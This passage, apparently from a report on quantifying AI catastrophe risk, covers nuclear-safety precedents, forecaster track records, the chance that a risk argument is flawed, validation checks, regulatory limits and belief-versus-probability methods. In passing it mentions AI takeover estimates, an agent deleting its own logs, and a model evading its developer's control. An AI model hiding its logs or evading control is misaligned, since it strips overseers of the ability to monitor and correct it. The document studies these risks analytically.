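Before 1975, designers worried most about a break in the largest coolant pipe. The Reactor Safety Study showed that breaks in smaller pipes and ordinary disturbances, such as a sudden loss of electrical load, could add more risk. It also found a weakness at one plant, where valves separated high-pressure cooling water from a low-pressure emergency system. If these valves failed, the accident could damage the core and release radioactivity past the containment building. Reactor owners had dealt with that weakness by the time of the 1978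 review.

NRC was slower to learn from the study as a whole. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that NRC's research and rules neglected the disturbances, small leaks and human errors that the study had identified as important. NRC responded to their report by telling its staff to avoid using the study and its method in regulation. Six months after the complaint, all three causes combined at Three Mile Island. The flow of water to the steam generators stopped, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission on the accident noted that the study had ranked this type of accident as the most probable for a similar reactor. NRC then reversed its policy of avoiding the study and its method.

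Other countries had acted sooner. Taylor includes the committee's account of how Swedish and German engineers changed their reactor designs in response to risk studies, and how a British study led to safety improvements at the industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. The owner of the Zion plant in Illinois later agreed to changes that would make some of the accidents identified in NUREG-1150 less frequent.

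The committee had a stake in the argument, since Rasmussen was one of its members, but its evidence is good. A ranking of accidents can be right even when the total is badly wrong, for example if every estimated frequency is ten times too low. A ranking is much less reliable when pathways have been left out, because a missing one might belong at the top. For AI, a team might correctly find that one safeguard matters more than another even if the team's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is wrong by a factor of 100.

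### The record of AI forecasters

Engineers could compare their estimates with some accidents. AI assessments rest much more on forecasters, and all the sources on AI in the review by Beard and colleagues relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Such opinions can be very accurate, as Lewis and colleagues illustrate with horse racing, where the final betting odds closely match the results over the long run. But handicappers and bettors see the outcomes of thousands of races, while AI forecasters have had few comparable outcomes and have erred in both directions.

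In 1965 the computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. More recent forecasters have instead tended to underestimate progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median domain expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its current panel was probably still underestimating progress substantially.

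This is a reason to expect dangerous capabilities sooner than these experts say. It is much weaker evidence that their probabilities of catastrophe are too low, because most of those depend on later stages that no benchmark measures. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about those stages.

Short-range forecasting records also provide little evidence about who judges rare events well. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The probability that none of them happens is 37% on the first forecaster's estimates and 90% on the second's. If none happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to one, although their estimates differ tenfold. Beard and colleagues accept that success at predicting AI milestones might be some evidence of a person's longer-range judgement, but they think the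 usual calibration tests are poorly suited to events without precedent.

The forecasting record is most useful for the early stages of a pathway. Experts who have repeatedly been surprised by AI progress should widen their ranges for what the next systems will do. On that question, readers can reasonably give more weight to people who were surprised less often.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

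All these tests concern the numbers inside a model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what a reader should believe given that the model itself may be mistaken. An analyst who calculates a probability of catastrophe has really calculated the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability the reader needs is

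P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer calculates that a new system has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. The calculation has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1%. The total is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101

or about one in 10,000. That is 100 times the developer's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Making the original calculation more precise, or lowering its answer to one in a billion, would hardly change the total.

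A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract 0.1–1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on the calculation. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. These rates come from other fields, and most of the errors would not change a conclusion, so they are only a rough guide to the chance of a serious flaw.

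The errors can enter in three places. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply a good theory badly, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. If T, M and C mean that each is adequate, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

An AI risk analyst might be 99.5% sure of the theory, 95% sure that the diagram of the pathway is adequate given the theory, and 99% sure of the code. The chance that at least one of the three is wrong is then 6.4%, and most of it comes from the diagram. A reviewer can use this breakdown to decide where to spend time.

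One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the real risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but a risk of one in a million has far more room to rise than to fall. Takeover estimates of around 5% could move either way. If the model behind a 5% estimate has a 30% chance of being flawed, the total risk is 3.8% if the risk given a flaw is 1%, and 9.5% if it is 20%. The argument therefore matters mainly for very low estimates. Thorstad's six probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, for example, multiply to 0.00002%. A reader who thinks there is a 1% chance that these contain a serious mistake, and a 5% risk of takeover if they do, should put the risk at 0.05% or more, which is at least 2,500 times higher.

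A second argument can reduce the uncertainty left by the first if the two are independent. This is the reply to another objection, that no system could ever be shown to be safe because no argument is ever certain. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in 10,000, and the developer's total falls to about two in a million. If the second is flawed in half the cases where the first is, perhaps because both rely on the same tests, the total is still about one in 20,000.

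The hardest input to defend is the risk given a flaw. Changing it from 1% to 0.01% in the developer's case lowers the total from one in 10,000 to two in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) shows how easily people can leave this input out. It discusses the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could create a dangerous black hole, and argues that the ceiling on its risk depends mostly on the chance, perhaps one in 10 or one in 100, that the safety assessment is wrong. That is correct for a ceiling, but an estimate also has to include the chance of disaster if the assessment is wrong, which most physicists would consider tiny. To estimate this chance for an AI system, a reader can ask what probability would have seemed reasonable without the argument, and try several answers. Any leak term in the model already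 covers unlisted pathways, so the reader should not count those again as a flaw.

### Validation without outcomes

Jackson and colleagues point out that analysts can't check an AI risk model against past catastrophes, the way insurers can check a flood model against flood records, because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose of estimating the risk. The experts at their workshop did not settle what standard of validation would be good enough, but they proposed several partial checks.

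One way to check the result is to test a single part of the model. Suppose a panel predicts that an AI system will raise novices' success at a hacking task from 10% to 30%, with a 90% range of 20–45%. In a trial with recruited novices, 60% succeed. The panel has underestimated this step, and analysts should suspect its answers on similar steps. They have to make this comparison before they use the trial to update the step, because the updated model will automatically match the trial. An accurate prediction would support only this step, under the trial's conditions. Checking a whole model against past attacks is harder, since sources often disagree widely about how much damage an attack did.

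Another check is sensitivity analysis. If a large change in one input barely affects the result, an error in that input matters less. If small, plausible changes reverse the conclusion, readers should not rely on a single figure.

Analysts can also use Shapley values to test whether the ranking of inputs is stable. These divide a change in the result among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could change. Suppose AI raises the number of attacks from 10 to 20 and the chance of success from 2% to 6%, so that expected successes rise from 0.2 to 1.2. If the number of attacks changes first, it adds 0.2 and the chance of success adds 0.8. In the other order, the number of attacks adds 0.6 and the chance of success adds 0.4. The averages are 0.4 for the number of attacks and 0.6 for the chance of success. If a second panel's answers also give the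 chance of success the larger average, the ranking is stable.

Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions. Similar results should raise confidence, and where the results differ, comparing them shows which assumptions matter most. Even if two models give different estimates of the total damage, both may show that the same safeguard out of three would prevent the most, which can be enough for a decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging the models as weather forecasters do, giving more weight to those that predict better. But weather forecasters learn every day which model was right. Models of AI catastrophe have no such outcomes to be checked against, so their weights would be another judgement.

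### Why stability does not show truth

A stable result shows that the analysts' choices of input values don't matter much within the model, but it can't reveal an error that every version of the model contains.

In the earlier example, a developer who may be careful or careless has three safeguards, each of which fails 16% of the time on average. If five panels estimated this figure at between 14% and 18%, and every analyst multiplied the three failure probabilities as if the failures were independent, the results would range only from 0.27% to 0.58% and the model would look stable. The correct answer is 4.3%, about ten times higher, because a careless developer's safeguards tend to fail together. Asking more panels would make everyone more confident in the result without correcting this error.

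Sensitivity analysis has the same limitation. An input may seem unimportant because the analysts left out the link through which it affects the result. In a model where human reviewers always see complete logs, the security of those logs has no effect on the result. Their security becomes important once someone adds the possibility that an agent deletes them.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence only if the models are independent. Pilditch's network and the bowtie preprint both used earlier estimates as inputs, and similar results from such models may reflect one person's judgement.

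In one respect, a reviewer can learn more from an unstable result than from a stable one. If reasonable changes to a model move its estimate from 0.1% to 20%, the reviewer knows that a precise estimate is unjustified, whatever the true probability is.

### A reviewer's checklist

The reviewer should not have helped to build the model. Jackson and colleagues report concern at the workshop about organisations that sell services to AI developers and later audit them. The checks below are ordered by effort. The first need only the report and its calculations, and the later ones require new evidence or a second team.

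| What to check | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| End state | Two readers disagree about whether an invented event would count |
| Traceability | An outsider can't follow a number from its source to the final result |
| Units | The analysts multiply a chance per attempt by a number of campaigns |
| Conditional stages | The reasons given for a late stage never mention the earlier ones |
| Choice of average | The headline is a median or geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean is several times higher |
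| Dependence | Moving related inputs together gives a much wider range than the published one |
| Influential experts | Leaving out one person changes the mean by more than half |
| Borrowed inputs | Estimates that supposedly confirm each other come from the same source |
| Calibration | Far more than one in ten known answers fall outside the experts' 90% ranges |
| Partial tests | The analysts changed their prediction after they saw the trial's result |
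| Coverage | Recent incidents fit none of the listed pathways |
| Operating conditions | The model starts at public release, although the developer already uses the system internally |
| Reproducibility | A second team's result lies outside the first team's published range |
| Very low totals | The calculated risk is far smaller than the chance that the argument contains a serious mistake |

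## Using the estimate in decisions

An estimate that fails some of a reviewer's checks can still be useful, because some decisions require much less of it than others. To choose between two safeguards, a developer only has to know which one removes more risk. To choose what to study next, it has to know which uncertain inputs could change its decision. But to show that a system's risk is below a fixed limit, the developer needs an estimate of the total risk and has to defend it against people who think it is too low.

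### Choosing between two safeguards

In this invented example, a company has decided to add one of two safeguards against terrorists who use its AI model to plan a biological attack. It expects terrorists to get useful help from its public chatbot twice a year and from a stolen copy of the model 0.5 times a year. A better filter would stop half the chatbot cases, or one a year. Better security would prevent 80% of the thefts, or 0.4 cases a year.

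The experts disagree about how often such help leads to a catastrophe. Their answers range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, so the total risk is uncertain by a factor of 100:

| Catastrophes per year | If help leads to catastrophe 1 time in 10,000 | If it does 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | 0.00025 | 0.025 |
| Better filter | 0.00015 | 0.015 |
| Better security | 0.00021 | 0.021 |

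The filter removes 2.5 times as much risk as the security does, whichever expert is right, because the number they dispute multiplies the risk from both routes equally and so cancels out.

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.001 catastrophes per year. With the filter, the company's estimated rate is well below the limit on the lowest answer and 15 times the limit on the highest. Using a central value doesn't settle whether the company meets the limit, because it fails at 1 in 1,000 and passes at 1 in 2,000.

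The ranking assumes that help from a stolen model is as dangerous as help from the chatbot, but thieves can strip out a model's safeguards and use it for months without anyone monitoring them. If this makes each theft more than 2.5 times as dangerous as a chatbot case, better security becomes the better choice. A threefold error in the ratio between the two routes could therefore reverse the ranking, although a hundredfold error in the overall level of risk would not.

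The ranking also doesn't show that either safeguard is worth buying. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the filter prevents between $1 million and $100 million of expected damage a year. A company that would have to pay $5 million a year for it needs to know whether help leads to a catastrophe more than 1 time in 2,000.

Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the largest sources of uncertainty and directing new tests at them. Here the largest source is the factor of 100, but research on it would not help the company choose between the filter and the security. To make that choice, the company should study how much more dangerous a stolen model is. Analysts therefore need to check which inputs would reverse the decision, as well as which ones change the total most.

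### Risk limits in other industries

The NRC adopted safety goals for American reactors in 1986. One is that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby resident's risk of a prompt accidental death. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the added risk should be at most one in two million a year. A second goal applies the same 0.1% to deaths from cancer. NRC staff also use a simpler benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, which would mean one accident a century in a fleet of 100 reactors. The goals guide the NRC's decisions but are not legal limits that each plant must prove it meets.

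The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 would meet that benchmark, but the doubts Lewis and colleagues raised made it weak evidence that reactors were that safe.

Aviation has a stricter limit. Murray and colleagues report that the Federal Aviation Administration requires any failure condition that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The limit applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators set it by assuming about 100 such types, which together would cause at most one catastrophe per ten million flight hours. An aircraft with 1,000 types could meet the limit for every type and still have a total rate ten times too high.

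A model that omits pathways can't show that an AI system meets a limit on total risk. Suppose the listed pathways add up to 0.0004 catastrophes per year and the limit is 0.001. The system meets the limit only if the unlisted pathways together add less than 0.0006, and the calculation contains no evidence that they do. A leak term can represent the unlisted pathways, but its value is a judgement that is very hard to test. An incomplete model can still show that a system exceeds the limit, because sound estimates for the listed pathways give a lower bound on the total. Murray and colleagues accept that a decision to release or withhold a system needs models that represent a large enough part of the possible risks.

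A limit must also specify whether it covers the risk from each developer or from all developers combined. If ten developers are each allowed to run a 0.1% risk per year, the public faces a risk of about 1% per year.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probabilities with fixed requirements. For AI, one fixed requirement could be that an agent must have no means of deleting its own logs, which an inspector could check without estimating the probability of catastrophe. It is much harder to guarantee how the model itself will behave, because developers understand so little of how it works. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research on systems whose safety people can prove. They also outline an arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare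 the results with limits set in advance. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers.

### What current rules require of AI developers

The European Union's code of practice and California's main law on advanced AI both use numbers to determine which developers and harms they cover, but neither sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

The European Commission released a code of practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers catastrophic and other large-scale risks. Developers who sign it commit to modelling each such risk and estimating the probability and severity of the harm. They can give the estimate as a probability distribution, but a word such as "moderate" is enough.

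Signatories then decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. They normally define tiers based on what their models can do, and may add risk estimates to these. They must apply a safety margin and go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. The margin must allow for, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. In the invented example, a central value of 1 in 1,000 could be ten times too low, so a cautious developer would aim for a tenth of its limit. The code doesn't set the limit or the size of the margin, so another developer could choose a looser limit and a smaller margin for the same risk.

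California's Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy, gives the definition of a catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

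- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion set the size of the harm, but the law gives no figure for how probable the harm must be before the risk counts as "material". Its definition also differs from the end states in most of the assessments discussed so far. An assessment of attacks that kill at least 40,000 people would miss many smaller incidents that the law covers. A series of 100 separate attacks that each do $20 million of damage would not meet the definition, because no single incident is large enough. Attacks by the ransomware gangs that Murray and colleagues modelled would probably not meet it either, because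 people direct those attacks.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they set and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. None of this requires them to calculate a probability. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a developer to publish vague words instead of a number.

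These rules may become stricter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that California was still working out how to implement SB 53 in November 2026. Later that month, the state recommended new legislation with safety and security standards for developers, but these are only proposals (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes all three states' laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

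### The case against a single probability

Even if a regulator set a limit, a single probability might be the wrong number to compare with it. Lohn's CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) argues that probability works well for chance but poorly for ignorance, and that ignorance dominates in AI risk. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the others.

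You have seen three of the six sides, and one of them has a star. The evidence therefore supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls belief. The other two sides you have seen have no star, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, is your ignorance. If someone insists on a probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

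An expert on AI risk could likewise give three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N). Two very different experts can then arrive at the same probability:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
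| Expert with full information | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost none | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert's 25% rests on evidence that leaves chance as the only source of uncertainty. The second expert's 25% would rise to 40% if C rose from 0.001 to 0.002. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had an initial median of 25%, and a policymaker who hears only that number can't tell whether it resembles the first expert's estimate or the second's.

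Lohn shows that the concerned group and the sceptics could have had the same belief in catastrophe. If C is 0.0005 for both groups, an N of 0.4995 gives the sceptics' 0.1% and an N of 0.0015 gives the concerned group's 25%. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe. Nobody asked them the questions that would show whether this is true.

Lohn would keep asking experts for probabilities, but he would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These extra questions take little effort to ask. He co-wrote Jackson and colleagues' paper, which calls for more quantitative modelling of AI risk. He thinks ordinary probability often suits cyberattacks, which are common enough to provide statistics.

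A defender of probability can reply that a distribution already distinguishes the two experts, since one would give a narrow curve around 25% and the other a very wide one. Lohn agrees that distributions are better than single numbers, but he objects that analysts have to choose a shape for the curve and can rarely justify their choice.

### Problems with combining beliefs

Belief and plausibility are harder to use when experts conflict. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe and combines them in several ways:

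| What the analyst assumes about the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is all ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| It is all evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| It is all evidence against a catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the last two rows, the experts agree on catastrophe to a degree of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe to a degree of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and so adds it to the plausibility.

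Discarding conflict can produce absurd results. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1%. Dempster's rule then gives the tumour 100%, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

Both rules also treat the experts as independent sources, although AI experts often rely on the same papers. Lohn suggests a version of geometric pooling for such cases. He acknowledges that it is an important shortcoming to have several rules that give strange and varied results, and that experts have had less practice judging belief than judging probability.

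A more basic difficulty is that belief and plausibility can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a safety measure would prevent the catastrophe but cost a tenth as much as the catastrophe. It is worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe is above 10%. For the expert with almost no information, the measure is not worthwhile if we use the belief of 0.1%, but it is if we use the plausibility of 99.7%. The decision therefore depends on how much of the ignorance we count towards catastrophe, and the measure is worthwhile if that share is above about 10%. Anyone who adopts or rejects the measure is acting as if they had a probability, even if they never state one.

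Always acting on plausibility would justify precautions against almost any unstudied danger, including dangers from the precautions themselves, but a policy of acting only on belief would ignore a new danger until evidence of it arrived. The two numbers therefore help explain a disagreement more than they help resolve it.

### Intervals and bands

A simpler compromise is to keep ordinary probabilities but report a range. With the filter, the invented company's risk is between 0.00015 and 0.015 per year. It would pass a limit of 0.1 and fail a limit of 0.0001, whichever expert is right. A limit of 0.001 falls inside the range, so the regulator has to choose whether to compare it with the top of the range, which protects the public, or the bottom, which favours the developer. Using the top also gives developers a reason to publish ranges that are too narrow, so someone independent should check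 them.

Order-of-magnitude bands, like those of Wisakanto and colleagues, are even less precise. They work better for a final result than for each stage of a pathway. If analysts know only a tenfold band for each of five stages, the product could lie anywhere in a 100,000-fold range. Bands can also hide differences that matter for choosing a safeguard. With the lowest expert answer, the company's risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 whether it adds the filter, better security or neither, so a report that gave only the band would make both safeguards look useless.
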